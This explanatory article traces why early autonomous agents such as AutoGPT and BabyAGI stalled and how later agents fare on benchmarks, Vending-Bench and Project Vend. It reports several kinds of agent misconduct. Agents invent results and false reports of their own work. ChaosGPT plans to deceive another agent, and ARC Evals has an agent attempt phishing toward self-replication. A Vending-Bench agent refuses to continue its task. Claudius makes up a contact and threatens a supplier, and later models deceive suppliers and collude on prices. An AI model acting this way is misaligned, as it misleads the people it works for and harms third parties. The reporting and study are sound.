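# Why early autonomous AI agents stalled on long tasks, and which of their limits are wearing away

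## What were the early autonomous agents and how did they work?

An autonomous AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, works towards a goal through a series of actions that it chooses itself. Such agents became widely known in the spring of 2023 through two small open-source programs, AutoGPT and BabyAGI. A user typed in a broad goal, such as planning a birthday party or building a website, and the program called the model repeatedly, giving it the results so far each time. Most runs repeated the same steps, strayed from the goal or produced nothing useful. Later agents use much the same loop but finish far longer tasks, so the loop alone cannot explain the early failures, and the models or the software around them must have changed.

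### From one call to a loop

A language model takes in text, called the prompt, and produces a reply, and each such exchange is a call. The model handles text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. Its context window is the amount of text it can take into account at once, including both the prompt and the reply. GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind AutoGPT, came in a version with a window of about 8,000 tokens, or some 6,000 words. *Auto-GPT Unmasked* (Xiao, 2023) assumes a full window in its example of a single AutoGPT step, with 6,400 tokens of prompt and 1,600 of reply.

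The model retains nothing from a call, so for a second call to build on the first, its prompt has to contain whatever matters from the first. A call also produces only text. If a model writes out a web search, some other program has to read that line and run the search.

Ordinary software can fill both gaps. It sends the model a goal and a list of permitted commands, reads the command in the reply, carries it out, adds the result to the next prompt and calls the model again. An agent is a language model that pursues a goal by repeatedly choosing an action and using the result to choose the next one. The software around it is the harness (many engineers say "scaffold"): the loop, the tools, the memory store and the logic for retrying after a failure. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents for long tasks, separates agent from harness in nearly the same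 way, but counts the method of prompting as part of the agent. By either definition, AutoGPT and BabyAGI were mostly harness, and OpenAI's models chose the actions.

### One cycle of AutoGPT

Toran Bruce Richards, founder of the Edinburgh company Significant Gravitas, uploaded AutoGPT to the code-sharing site GitHub on 30 March 2023, according to *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm* (Kahn, 2023).

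A run began with the user's goal. *Decoding Auto-GPT*, a walk-through from Maarten Grootendorst's newsletter, follows a request for a vegan chocolate recipe. A preliminary call to GPT-4 turned the request into a role, "RecipeGPT", with a short description and up to five goals. These went into the system prompt, the text placed at the start of every later call. The prompt also included the agent's limits, its available commands and resources, an instruction to criticise its own work, and the exact format for replies. The commands Xiao found in the source code included web search, reading and writing files, running code and generating images.

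Xiao also printed one complete step from a run. The agent was VueGPT, which a user had set up to build websites with Vue, a toolkit for web pages, and its task was a to-do list site. The reply came in fixed fields:

- Thoughts: check whether a newer version of Vue exists, then move on to the site.
- Reasoning: the newest stable version brings the latest features and fixes, and the site is the primary goal.
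- Plan: look for updates; install them if there are any; if not, start on the site.
- Criticism: "None".
- Next action: the command "google", with the search text "VueJS latest version update".

The thoughts and reasoning fields come before the command because a model writes its reply from beginning to end, so what it has already written can influence which command it chooses. AutoGPT took this approach from ReAct, an earlier prompting method that alternates written reasoning with actions. The criticism field was meant to catch mistakes before they became actions, but in this step it contains only one word. The plan also contains little, just the version check and an intention to start.

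Dan Chen described a somewhat stricter arrangement in *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, an article for the investment firm Sequoia. He had spent an afternoon that spring reading the code of several agents, and found that AutoGPT called the model a second time, essentially to have it review the proposed action and say whether it was good or bad. The review still came from the same kind of model, with no outside check on the facts.

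The program printed a line of options for the user below VueGPT's chosen command. Typing "y" authorised the command, "y -N" authorised the next N commands, and "n" ended the program. The user could also type feedback, which the program added to the next prompt. After a "y", the program ran the search and saved the results.

The harness then converted the prompt and the result into embeddings, lists of numbers that lie close together when two texts have similar meanings, and stored them in a vector database, which software can search by similarity. According to *Decoding Auto-GPT*, the next cycle began with the harness retrieving the earlier steps. GPT-4 summarised them, and the summary went into the new prompt. On the first cycle, when there was no history to summarise, the prompt had the words "I was created" in place of the summary. In the code Dan Chen read, however, each call included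 the earlier reasoning and actions themselves, up to the token limit. The project was changing quickly, so both descriptions may be right for different versions. In both, the database could hold far more than the model received at any one step.

The cycle then repeated until the model chose the command that marks a task as complete, or until the user stopped it.

As Richards released it, AutoGPT was a supervised program that paused for the user's approval after every step. To run it unattended, with no person approving or correcting the steps between the goal and the end, the user had to switch on a setting called Continuous Mode. AutoGPT's user guide marks the setting "NOT recommended" and warns that the program may run forever or do things that the user would not usually authorise. The demonstration videos from that spring are weak evidence of what the agents could do alone, because such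 videos seldom show how often somebody typed "y" to approve a step or typed a correction, and Dan Chen thought the demos were cherry-picked.

### BabyAGI and its task list

Yohei Nakajima, a partner at the venture capital firm Untapped Capital in Seattle, created BabyAGI. He told Kahn that he was primarily an investor and new to GitHub. He had noticed people using ChatGPT as a "co-founder" for start-ups and wondered whether GPT-4 could run the entire company. He shared a prototype on Twitter on 28 March 2023, two days before AutoGPT appeared. A friend named it after artificial general intelligence, the hypothetical AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks. Nakajima (2023) denied any such implication in his notes to *babyagi*. He published a cut-down version of the script with 140 lines, 105 of them code.

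AutoGPT's model wrote out a fresh plan at every step. BabyAGI kept the plan outside the model, as a list of tasks, and used three kinds of model call to work on it:

1. The script takes the first task off the list.
2. An execution call receives the overall objective, the task and some context from earlier tasks, and returns a result in the form of text.
3. The script stores that result in a vector database.
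4. A task-creation call receives the objective, the latest result and the tasks still waiting, and returns new tasks. A prioritisation call then puts the whole list in a new order.

After that the script goes back to the top. Nakajima described it as an infinite loop.

LangChain, which makes a toolkit for linking model calls together, rebuilt the design and printed a short run in its *BabyAGI User Guide*. The objective was to write a weather report for San Francisco that day. The task list began with one item, to make a to-do list, and grew to five tasks after one cycle and nine after two. The nine included research into historical weather patterns and a comparison of the day's forecast with the historical average. The program stopped after three cycles, the limit set in the guide, without producing a weather report.

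Some of that growth came from the wording of the prompts. The task-creation prompt included a request for new tasks after every result, and the prioritisation prompt included the instruction "Do not remove any tasks." In this run, the loop added five tasks for each one it removed. At that rate the list would never empty, and the loop had no other test of whether it had reached the objective.

The model had no source of weather data, but in the second cycle it generated a statement that it had gathered a forecast of 55 to 68 degrees Fahrenheit. In the third it gave a range of 60 to 70, along with clear skies and a current temperature of 65. The guide openly introduces BabyAGI as an agent that can "generate and pretend to execute tasks". Nakajima's original did not act on its answers either, according to Kahn, but LangChain's developers and others soon added tools. In LangChain's *BabyAGI*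 documentation, a run without tools also produces a list of tasks and no concrete results.

The code also helped cause the mismatch between the two forecasts. LangChain's version passed the execution call the names of up to five earlier tasks but not their results, so the prompt for the third cycle did not contain the range from the second.

### The public response

AutoGPT collected 44,000 stars (public bookmarks) on GitHub in seven days, by Xiao's count, and *Decoding Auto-GPT* later put the total above 140,000. Dan Chen noted that the project had more stars than PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and the Python language. Kahn described videos of BabyAGI running a sales-prospecting operation, and people who used AutoGPT to research products, prepare for podcasts or debug software.

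Stars measure curiosity, since anyone can give a program one without running it. AutoGPT's makers were more modest about it than many of their admirers. The project page, Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT*, described the program as "Not a polished application or product, just an experiment". It also warned that AutoGPT might do badly in complex business settings, and asked anyone who found otherwise to share the results.

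### Long tasks, long context windows and lasting memory

Complaints that these agents "could not handle anything long" or "forgot what they were doing" run together three properties that Chen and colleagues separate.

The length of a task is the number of dependent steps it requires, however many steps an agent takes. BabyAGI could have spent a hundred cycles on its weather report, and the report would still have been a short task. Having many independent steps does not make a task long either. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a research group that tests AI systems, counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share them out. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already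 failed.

The context window, by contrast, is a property of the model. Lasting memory is a property of the whole system, and means that information from one step or session remains available at a later one. A long task, a large context window and lasting memory can each be present without the others. A harness can carry a long task through a short window by replacing the earlier part of the run with a summary, which engineers call compaction, but this risks losing a detail that matters later. A system with a very large window has no lasting memory if every session starts blank. A chatbot that stores a user's preferences has lasting memory but may never face a long task.

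AutoGPT had a persistent database and a small context window. When a run lost track of what it was doing, the missing fact might well have been in the database but not in the prompt, a problem that a bigger database would not have solved.

Researchers mostly compare agents across years by their time horizon, which is the length of task at which they predict an agent will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. They measure a task's length by how long a skilled human needs to complete it. The time horizon describes the difficulty of the work, and METR states that it does not mean how long an agent can run on its own.

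### Four explanations for the stalls

People who examined these programs in 2023 disagreed about what was wrong. Xiao blamed both the narrow set of commands and GPT-4's weakness at breaking a problem into parts. Dan Chen thought the reasoning was "pretty good" but that the agents had trouble carrying out actions. An agent would try to open a tweet, get an error because it was not logged in, and then get stuck.

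Planning and tools are two of the four usual explanations for why early agents stalled. If planning was the weak point, an agent given a sound plan by a human should have got much further. If the tools were at fault, the same model should do markedly better in a better harness. The third explanation is memory and persistence: the agent lost track of its goal or its earlier results, or stopped before the work was complete. If so, larger context windows, better summaries and training to keep going should lengthen the tasks that agents can finish. The fourth is that errors accumulate. Each step may go wrong and later steps depend on it, so the chance of success falls as the task gets longer. In that case, agents would do better if they made fewer errors per step or noticed and undid their mistakes in time.

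A single run can fit all four explanations. LangChain's weather agent had no weather data, which is a fault of tools, and its prompts left out earlier results, which is a fault of memory. It also planned nine further tasks for a job that needed perhaps two, and if it had reached the report, the report would have included an invented temperature. Telling the explanations apart takes many runs, and experiments that change one of these factors while keeping the others fixed.

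## What happened when people left them running in 2023?

Nobody counted how many AutoGPT runs succeeded in the spring of 2023. The public record consists mostly of people describing a few runs of their own. In *On AutoGPT*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) looked that April for anything the program had accomplished and found almost nothing. Some users liked it for market research, but GPT-4 or Microsoft's Bing could do most of that work unaided. Otherwise he found "a surprising amount of dead silence". The silence is hard to interpret. As he acknowledged, people with a working agent may have preferred using it to writing about it. But enthusiasts were posting a great deal about AutoGPT, and they would probably have posted about a real success.

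### Reports from people who tried them

New Atlas' *The insane promise* (2023) describes four bots that one writer at the technology site tried. The best looked for easy campfire songs. It picked five, swapped one for another without notice, and saved lyrics and chords to text files, which was close to what the writer wanted. It then looked for more songs, spending at least ten more steps on music websites without adding anything, until the writer stopped it. A birthday-card bot ran for ten minutes and returned the writer's own text with three short bullet points about how the card might look. A bot for finding technology stories got stuck in a loop of Google searches almost at once. A bot for managing social media had produced only a bland strategy document after 20 steps and was also looping.

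The tester at Tom's Hardware, a computing site, got further with a three-page website for an invented design company. The goals included an instruction to stop, so that the run would end. After 45 minutes and dozens of steps, AutoGPT had written all three pages. The privacy policy listed personal data the company might collect, although the tester had specified that it collects no user data. The home page advertised a team of experienced developers who did not exist. In another session, AutoGPT drafted a Windows tutorial and proposed testing it on a sample group of users. The tester approved the step, wondering where the users would come from. About ten seconds later, the program output a statement that it had refined the tutorial based on their feedback.

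The same tester asked BabyAGI for five Windows tutorials. It wrote the first, then replaced its whole task list and began again at number one, and it was still running when the tester shut it down. This fits BabyAGI's design, in which the agent constantly rewrites its task list.

Dan Corin's *Auto-GPT* (2023) is more useful than either, because it includes parts of his logs. It covers his third attempt to get results from the program. He first asked for investments to buy and a list of trades. The agent found a Forbes article and kept trying to download it, even after he typed a new request. He restarted with the same goals. The agent wrote a five-point plan, beginning with an analysis of the current portfolio, and then chose the command "do_nothing". When Corin typed that he wanted some stocks worth investing in, the agent replied with the same five points and the same command.

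He then tried easier jobs. An agent planning a dinner party found an article with recipes but got stuck on it. AutoGPT had made up a question about which appetisers could be prepared in advance, and the article did not answer it. The last agent only had to find a healthy recipe and save it to a file. After several visits to the same website, it recommended a Tuscan vegetable soup, with a link to a page that did not exist.

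Corin was watching and correcting these runs, so a lack of supervision cannot explain why they failed. There is less evidence about unattended runs. Xiao cited several tweets about copies of AutoGPT that were still looping after an entire night. Analytics India Magazine also reported the overnight loops, but it included Xiao's example about holiday recipes, so it is hardly an independent source. New Atlas and Corin both watched loops happen, so only the claim that they lasted all night depends on the tweets.

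Some testers were kinder. The AI researcher Jim Fan wrote in a post that Gizmodo Australia reprinted that AutoGPT could solve certain simple, well-defined tasks well, but was unreliable "most of the time" on the harder tasks that would be truly useful.

Another weakness of these reports is that it is often unclear which model was choosing the actions. AutoGPT could run on GPT-4 or on the older and cheaper GPT-3.5, and Mowshowitz noted that people without access to GPT-4 had to use GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 may therefore be responsible for some of AutoGPT's bad reputation.

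### What a run cost

Xiao's best-known criticism was about money. OpenAI charged $0.03 per 1,000 tokens of prompt and $0.06 per 1,000 tokens of reply for GPT-4's 8,000-token version. Xiao assumed a full window at every step:

- 6,400 prompt tokens cost $0.192.
- 1,600 reply tokens cost $0.096.
- One step therefore costs $0.288, and 50 steps cost $14.40.

In his experience, small tasks commonly averaged fifty steps. He added that AutoGPT had no way to save a successful series of actions. Somebody who had paid $14.40 for a Christmas recipe would have to pay it again for a Thanksgiving one.

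The arithmetic is right, but the total is closer to the maximum cost of a run than to the typical cost. New Atlas' song finder made 94 requests for about 45 cents, or roughly half a cent per request, which is a sixtieth of Xiao's figure. That seems too low for GPT-4, because half a cent would pay for only about 160 tokens of prompt and no reply, and AutoGPT's standing instructions alone would have needed more. Most of the 94 requests probably went to GPT-3.5 or another cheap service. The real price of a GPT-4 run presumably lay between the two figures.

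Xiao estimated that a GPT-4 call took about ten seconds, so AutoGPT could make nearly 2,900 calls in an eight-hour overnight run. At $0.288 each, they would have cost about $830. Anyone who let it loop all night without a large bill must have been using short prompts, a cheaper model or a spending limit.

### ChaosGPT

The most famous unattended run was a stunt called ChaosGPT. In early April 2023 a user gave a modified AutoGPT goals that included destroying humanity, establishing global dominance and attaining immortality. The user ran it in Continuous Mode, without approving its actions, and posted a video of the run. According to The Decoder, the agent ran on GPT-3.5, and its assigned role was a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI".

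VICE's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023) describes how ChaosGPT began with a plan to find the most destructive weapons available. It searched Google and concluded from a news article that the most powerful was the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet nuclear device tested in 1961. It then decided to tweet about the bomb to attract followers interested in such weapons. It also started a second agent, running on GPT-3.5, to do more research, but that agent replied that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT generated a plan to deceive the agent into ignoring its programming, and when that failed, went back to searching Google.

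At the time of VICE's article, the result was two tweets on an account with 19 followers. The video got more than 119,000 views in a week, according to Know Your Meme.

The ChaosGPT run is weak evidence about why agents stalled. There was only one run, its maker picked the goals for effect, and no agent could have reached them with a search engine, some files and a Twitter account. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* (2023) attributed the harmless outcome to a lack of both intelligence and means. Either would have been enough to make the agent fail, so we can't tell from this run which one mattered. What ChaosGPT implies about danger is a separate question that depends more on what people will ask stronger agents to do.

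### The same program with different models

A better test keeps the program fixed and changes only the model. *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (Yang, Yue and He, 2023) did this with two existing sets of tasks.

WebShop is a simulated online store with about 1.18 million products copied from Amazon. The agent receives a shopping request, such as one for a faux leather folding storage box of a given size for under $160, and can search, click, go back and buy. It succeeds only if it buys an item that matches the request on product, attributes, options and price. ALFWorld is a text game about household chores, such as heating a mug and putting it on the countertop.

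Yang and colleagues gave AutoGPT the request as its goal and presented each permitted action as a tool, with one to three examples of its use. AutoGPT did poorly without the examples. It could take up to 20 steps in WebShop and 35 in ALFWorld. For comparison, they ran small models trained to imitate demonstrations of these tasks, and allowed them 100 steps in WebShop and 50 in ALFWorld.

| System | WebShop (50 tasks) | ALFWorld (134 games) |
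|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT with GPT-4 | 24% | 48.5% |
| AutoGPT with Claude | 14% | 8.2% |
| AutoGPT with GPT-3.5 | 12% | 7.5% |
| AutoGPT with Vicuna, a small open model | 0% | 0% |
| Best imitation model | 22.7% | 30.6% |

On WebShop, GPT-4 made 12 purchases and GPT-3.5 made six, but each model had only one run, so the gap could be luck. On ALFWorld, GPT-4 finished 65 games, about half, and GPT-3.5 finished ten, a gap too large to be luck. Both models had the same loop, memory and tools, so the difference must come from the models. The loop has no fatal flaw, at least for tasks of this length, since GPT-4 finished half the games with it.

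The swap does not show which ability GPT-3.5 lacked. Yang and colleagues saw that GPT-3.5 and Claude had trouble with unstated steps, such as working out how to heat a mug. The WebShop figures also suggest a difference in caution, which matters because in a real shop, buying nothing is often better than buying the wrong thing. With GPT-3.5, AutoGPT bought something in 86% of the tasks, and the purchase was right 14% of the time. With GPT-4, it bought something in 68% of the tasks and was right 35% of the time.

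In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues kept the same models but added suggestions from the imitation model to AutoGPT's prompt at each step. In WebShop, five suggestions raised GPT-3.5's score from 12% to 23%, almost level with unaided GPT-4, and raised GPT-4's to 32%. In ALFWorld, the imitation model often kept recommending the same useless move. GPT-4 mostly ignored the bad advice and rose slightly to 51.5%, but GPT-3.5 followed it, repeated itself and fell to 3%. The suggestions could therefore make up for a weaker model in WebShop, but they made it worse in ALFWorld, where it failed to recognise bad advice.

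Yang and colleagues concluded that AutoGPT had shown its potential for practical use. That seems generous, since it failed three-quarters of its shopping tasks. They also conceded that two benchmarks cannot represent the variety of real tasks.

### The ARC Evals study

WebShop and ALFWorld are closed environments that allow only a short list of actions. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) at ARC Evals, which later became METR, gave agents a server, an internet connection and much looser instructions. They wanted to know how close agents were to "autonomous replication and adaptation", meaning that an agent could earn money, buy computing power, install copies of itself and change its approach when a strategy failed. All 12 of their tasks were meant to be easier than doing this.

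They built four agents of their own on the same kind of loop as AutoGPT:

- GPT-4-simple could run commands on the server and write down its reasoning.
- GPT-4-delegate could also use a web browser and hand subtasks to new copies of itself, each starting with an empty history.
- GPT-4-early-delegate had nearly the same harness with a pre-release version of GPT-4.
- Claude-assistant had the features of GPT-4-delegate but ran on Anthropic's Claude 1.3.

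Each agent tried each task once, for a total of 48 runs. Human overseers watched but did not help with the work. They checked actions that might affect the outside world, simulated the results of some, and stepped in when the tools malfunctioned. They also overrode refusals, for instance by replacing "I cannot complete this task" with a sentence about making a plan, because the study tested ability, not willingness.

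Nine of the 48 runs succeeded and three partly succeeded. All four agents found a password in the server's files. Two made a phone call through Twilio, an online telephone service, and two used Wikipedia to find the number of valid votes in Austria's 2022 presidential election. One listed the BBC's ten most-read articles. No agent completed any of the other eight tasks, which included creating a Bitcoin wallet, counting the dogs in a picture, finding two recent hires at a company and their email addresses, and installing a language model on a rented server.

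GPT-4-delegate did best, passing all four tasks that any agent passed. Six of its eight failures ended in repetition, such as running the same broken script or clicking around the same website. The other agents failed in more varied ways. Claude-assistant treated its valid Twilio credentials as invalid, and invented an answer about the company's new employees. GPT-4-early-delegate made up a dataset and passwords for OpenAI's service. GPT-4-simple described the steps of one task without carrying them out. Two agents failed to make their own program restart automatically because they never switched on the service that runs scheduled jobs.

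The longest run that Kinniment and colleagues describe shows several of these faults in sequence. GPT-4-delegate had to obtain a Harvard student's login details with a phishing email (the student had agreed to take part). The run took more than a hundred actions across more than a dozen subtasks. The agent delegated the background research to a copy of itself but didn't mention that the target was at Harvard, so the copy researched someone else with the same name. The agent then used that person's details to personalise the email. To fake the Harvard login page, it summarised the real page and built a new one from the summary, but the result looked nothing like the original. Finally, it tried to sign up for web hosting with a made-up email address, although it had a working account. A security check stopped it at the first company, and at the second it kept clicking the wrong element until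 the run ended.

Kinniment and colleagues found that the agents often proposed plausible plans and carried out many individual steps, but consistently failed to overcome difficulties that arose. They could recover from some mistakes, especially when they got an explicit error message.

Comparing the three GPT-4 agents gives a rough check on Yang and colleagues' result. The pre-release model passed one task and the released model passed four in nearly the same harness, but the pre-release model also had a much shorter context window (about 6,000 words against 32,000 tokens), so this comparison is less clean. The released model passed two tasks in the simple harness and four in the fuller one. Both of the extra tasks involved reading a web page, and the researchers had used one of them in developing their browser. The model and the harness both seem to have mattered, but one attempt per task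 is too few to tell how much.

Kinniment and colleagues did not present these scores as GPT-4's limit. They expected better harnesses and further training to produce more capable agents, and they did not rule out that the next generation would be able to replicate itself.

### Three benchmarks from 2023

Larger tests with automatic scoring arrived in the second half of the year. *WebArena* (2023) has 812 tasks on working imitations of a shop, a forum, a site for sharing code and a system for managing a website. *SWE-bench* (2023) has 2,294 problems that users reported in 12 real Python projects, and the model has to fix them by changing the project's code. *GAIA* (2023) has several hundred questions with short, checkable answers that take research to find. One asks for the city where certain Vietnamese specimens mentioned in a 2010 paper are kept.

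| Benchmark | Leading score at launch | People |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 14.4% (GPT-4 agent) | 78.2% |
| GAIA | 14.6% (GPT-4 with hand-picked plugins) | 91% |
| SWE-bench | 1.96% (Claude 2) | no score |

SWE-bench needs no human score in the same sense, because each problem comes from an issue for which somebody had already submitted a fix.

In the GAIA test results collected in *MMAC-Copilot* (2024), AutoGPT with GPT-4 answered 5% of the questions correctly, and GPT-4 alone answered 4%. AutoGPT's loop helped on the easiest of the three levels, where the score rose from about 10% to 15%. On the middle level the score fell from 1.9% to 0.6%, and on the hardest both scored zero. Plugins, which gave GPT-4 extra tools, helped far more than the loop, but a person chose them to suit each question, doing part of the agent's job.

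These launch scores don't show what agents can do in 2026. On WebArena, *WebOperator* (2025) lists an agent called ScribeAgent at 53%. It ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so the figure is a minimum for today's agents. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still gives 35–45% as the state of the art, which was already out of date. Humans scored 78%, and *WebATLAS* (2025) attributes the missing 22% largely to tasks that cannot be done at all. If so, an agent at 53% had completed about two thirds of the feasible tasks.

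The 1.96% score on SWE-bench is now only of historical interest. The highest GAIA score in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) is 64.8%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. That test used 165 public questions, whereas AutoGPT's 5% came from a private set, so the scores are only roughly comparable. Opus 4's run cost $666, or about $4 a question. The slightly older Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 64.2% for 74 cents a question, about a twentieth of Xiao's estimate for a small AutoGPT task.

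## How did later unattended runs go wrong, and how do they go now?

Most tests in 2023 used short tasks with a definite end. From early 2025, several groups had agents work for months, simulated or real, on jobs that were much longer or had no natural end, such as running a shop, raising money or playing through a long video game. Most individual steps are easy for a person, so these runs mainly test whether an agent can keep acting sensibly for a long time. Agents in the first runs often could not. The best agents of late 2026 no longer fail in this way, but they still make serious mistakes, and people helped with several of the best-known runs.

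### Vending-Bench

In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson, who founded the AI-testing company Andon Labs, gave each agent a simulated vending machine to manage. The agent started with $500 and paid a $2 daily fee. It had to find suppliers with a search engine, order goods by email and set prices. A second agent stood in for a human worker, stocking the machine and collecting the cash on request. GPT-4o wrote the suppliers' replies, and a formula calculated each day's sales from prices, product range, weekday, season and weather.

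The harness was a plain loop. At each step the model received the last 30,000 tokens of the run, and it could save notes in three kinds of memory store. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages and took five to ten hours, with no person taking part. If the model replied without using a tool, the harness sent a message telling it to continue its mission.

Each model had five runs, and one person did the same job once, for five hours. The score was the business's final net worth, including unsold stock.

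| | Average | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini (OpenAI) | $907 | $369 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

Sonnet's results varied widely between runs in the same harness. Its average score was more than twice the human's, but it increased its net worth in only three of its five runs and sold nothing in one. In its best run, it tracked the stock and daily sales of its products and worked out that sales rose at weekends, which the human had missed.

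### One breakdown from start to finish

Sonnet's shortest run went wrong when the agent assumed that its goods had arrived before they had. Suppliers' confirmation emails gave an expected arrival date. The agent told the second agent to stock the machine, and the second agent reported errors because the goods were not in storage.

Checking again later would have solved the problem. Instead the agent made a second mistake. It concluded that the business would fail after ten days without sales, when the real rule was ten days in a row without paying the fee. The numbered messages in the log show what followed:

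- 190: It searched the web for emergency contacts for a vending machine failure.
- 193: It emailed an "Executive Team", which did not exist, about the coming collapse.
- 245: It gave notice that the business was closing. The simulation kept charging the daily fee.
- 311: It reported the fee as an unauthorised charge.
- 359: It wrote to the FBI about an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime".
- 391: The harness had told it to continue, and it refused, on the grounds that the business was dead and the FBI had its assets.
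- 430: It declared the business physically non-existent under the laws of the universe.
- 1,076: Its last reply was blank.

At message 411 the agent put its remaining money at $476, enough to pay the fee for another 238 days. The original mistake had cost it almost nothing. Its later actions did the damage, as each message built on the last wrong conclusion.

Most of the other failures began with the same misreading of delivery dates. In o3-mini's worst run, the agent typed the names of its tools as ordinary text, which had no effect, and continued for about 1,300 messages. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half its starting money. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storage once, too early, then emailed the supplier legal threats every day, eventually giving the supplier one second's notice.

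Agents rarely recovered. In one case, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that its business had failed, then more than 800 messages later noticed the date on a delivery email, restocked the machine and made some sales. These logs support the explanation that errors accumulate and suggest that noticing a mistake matters at least as much as avoiding it.

### Did the agents fail when the context window filled up?

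The agents could see only 30,000 tokens of their history, but outgrowing that window does not appear to explain why they broke down. Backlund and Petersson compared, for nine models, the average day on which the window filled and the average day on which sales stopped, and found a correlation of only 0.167, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Sonnet's sales stopped 51 days after its window filled, while Gemini 2.0 Pro's stopped 86 days before. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini, agents with a larger window did worse than those with a smaller one.

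Nine averages are too few to rule out a fairly strong link. The breakdown over the delivery is better evidence, because the delivery email was probably still in the prompt when the agent misread it. Sonnet's window took 51 simulated days to fill on average, and that run covered only about 18. Lost details may still have mattered in longer runs.

### Vending-Bench 2

Andon Labs has since replaced the test with a harder one that lasts a simulated year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, it adds suppliers who try to cheat, deliveries that fail and customers who demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end, so the dollar figures can't be compared with those from the first version.

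In February 2026 Futurism reported an average of just over $8,000 for Claude Opus 4.6, then well ahead of Gemini 3 Pro at just under $5,500. By September, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* and its post *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) had these averages:

| Model | Developer | Final balance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 |
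| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 |

The best model's runs have also become more consistent. Andon Labs reports that GPT-6 Astra's five runs had a spread of $1,074 either side of the average. If one of them had stalled near the starting $500, as Sonnet's did in 2025, the spread would have been several times larger.

Agents still have plenty of room to improve. According to Epoch AI, Andon Labs, which designed the test, estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, four times GPT-6 Astra's balance. An ordinary person might earn far less, and the one person who tried the first version did worse than Sonnet's average.

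Newer models do not always earn more. Opus 5.5 made less than Opus 5, and in November Claude Fable 5.2, one of Anthropic's newest models, came only twelfth. Andon Labs' explanation, relayed by the Chinese AI news outlet 新智元 in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), was that Fable 5.2 recognised the test and recalled details of the original paper. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and customers' complaints for exam questions. It also ordered too little at a time to get wholesale prices, and bargained weakly. None of this resembles the collapses of 2025. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark with vending machines at several sites, notes more generally that final results reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed.

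A high balance can also hide bad conduct. Andon Labs found that all three models it tested in September deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories to bargain with, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes an earlier contest between agents with vending machines on the same street, in which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it.

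### Project Vend

Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the same kind of business with real goods in the spring of 2025. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, an agent nicknamed Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, managed a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, made up of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers on Slack, a workplace chat service. Andon Labs' staff stacked the shelves and acted as the wholesaler.

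The shop lost money. Employees talked Claudius into giving discounts and free items. One employee started a craze for tungsten cubes as a joke, and Claudius sold them for less than it had paid. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

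Corrections did not last either. An employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

Claudius's strangest failure began on 31 March, when it made up a conversation about restocking with "Sarah" from Andon Labs, where no such person worked. When a real employee objected, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the home of the Simpsons. The next morning it promised to deliver orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees replied that a language model cannot wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

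Then Claudius noticed that it was April Fools' Day. Its notes described an invented meeting with security, where it had supposedly learned that somebody had modified it, as a joke, to believe it was human. After that it went back to normal. The episode had also started with an invention, but Anthropic could not explain exactly what had set it off or how Claudius recovered.

The second phase went much better. Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) describes newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5), a system for tracking customers and orders, a web browser, and an inventory that always showed what each item had cost. Weeks with losses largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic counted among the most effective changes a simple procedure that required Claudius to check prices and delivery times before answering a request. But the models, tools and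 instructions all changed, and the staff were getting tired of haggling, so it is hard to say how much each change contributed.

Adding a manager helped less. An agent called Seymour Cash became chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and Cash approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused it. Some nights the two agents chatted until morning about "eternal transcendence". Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses, a problem AutoGPT also had when it reviewed its own work.

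Anthropic admitted that the agents still needed "a great deal of human support". Claudius could not pay for anything without going through a person. A staff member stopped it and Cash from agreeing to an onion contract that would have broken a 1958 law. The project's overseers also had to step in after Claudius announced that an employee called Mihir was the new chief executive. Andon Labs' other machines had help too. The company's *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), which covers seven machines, mentions that its staff might order and restock goods for a fee when an agent asked.

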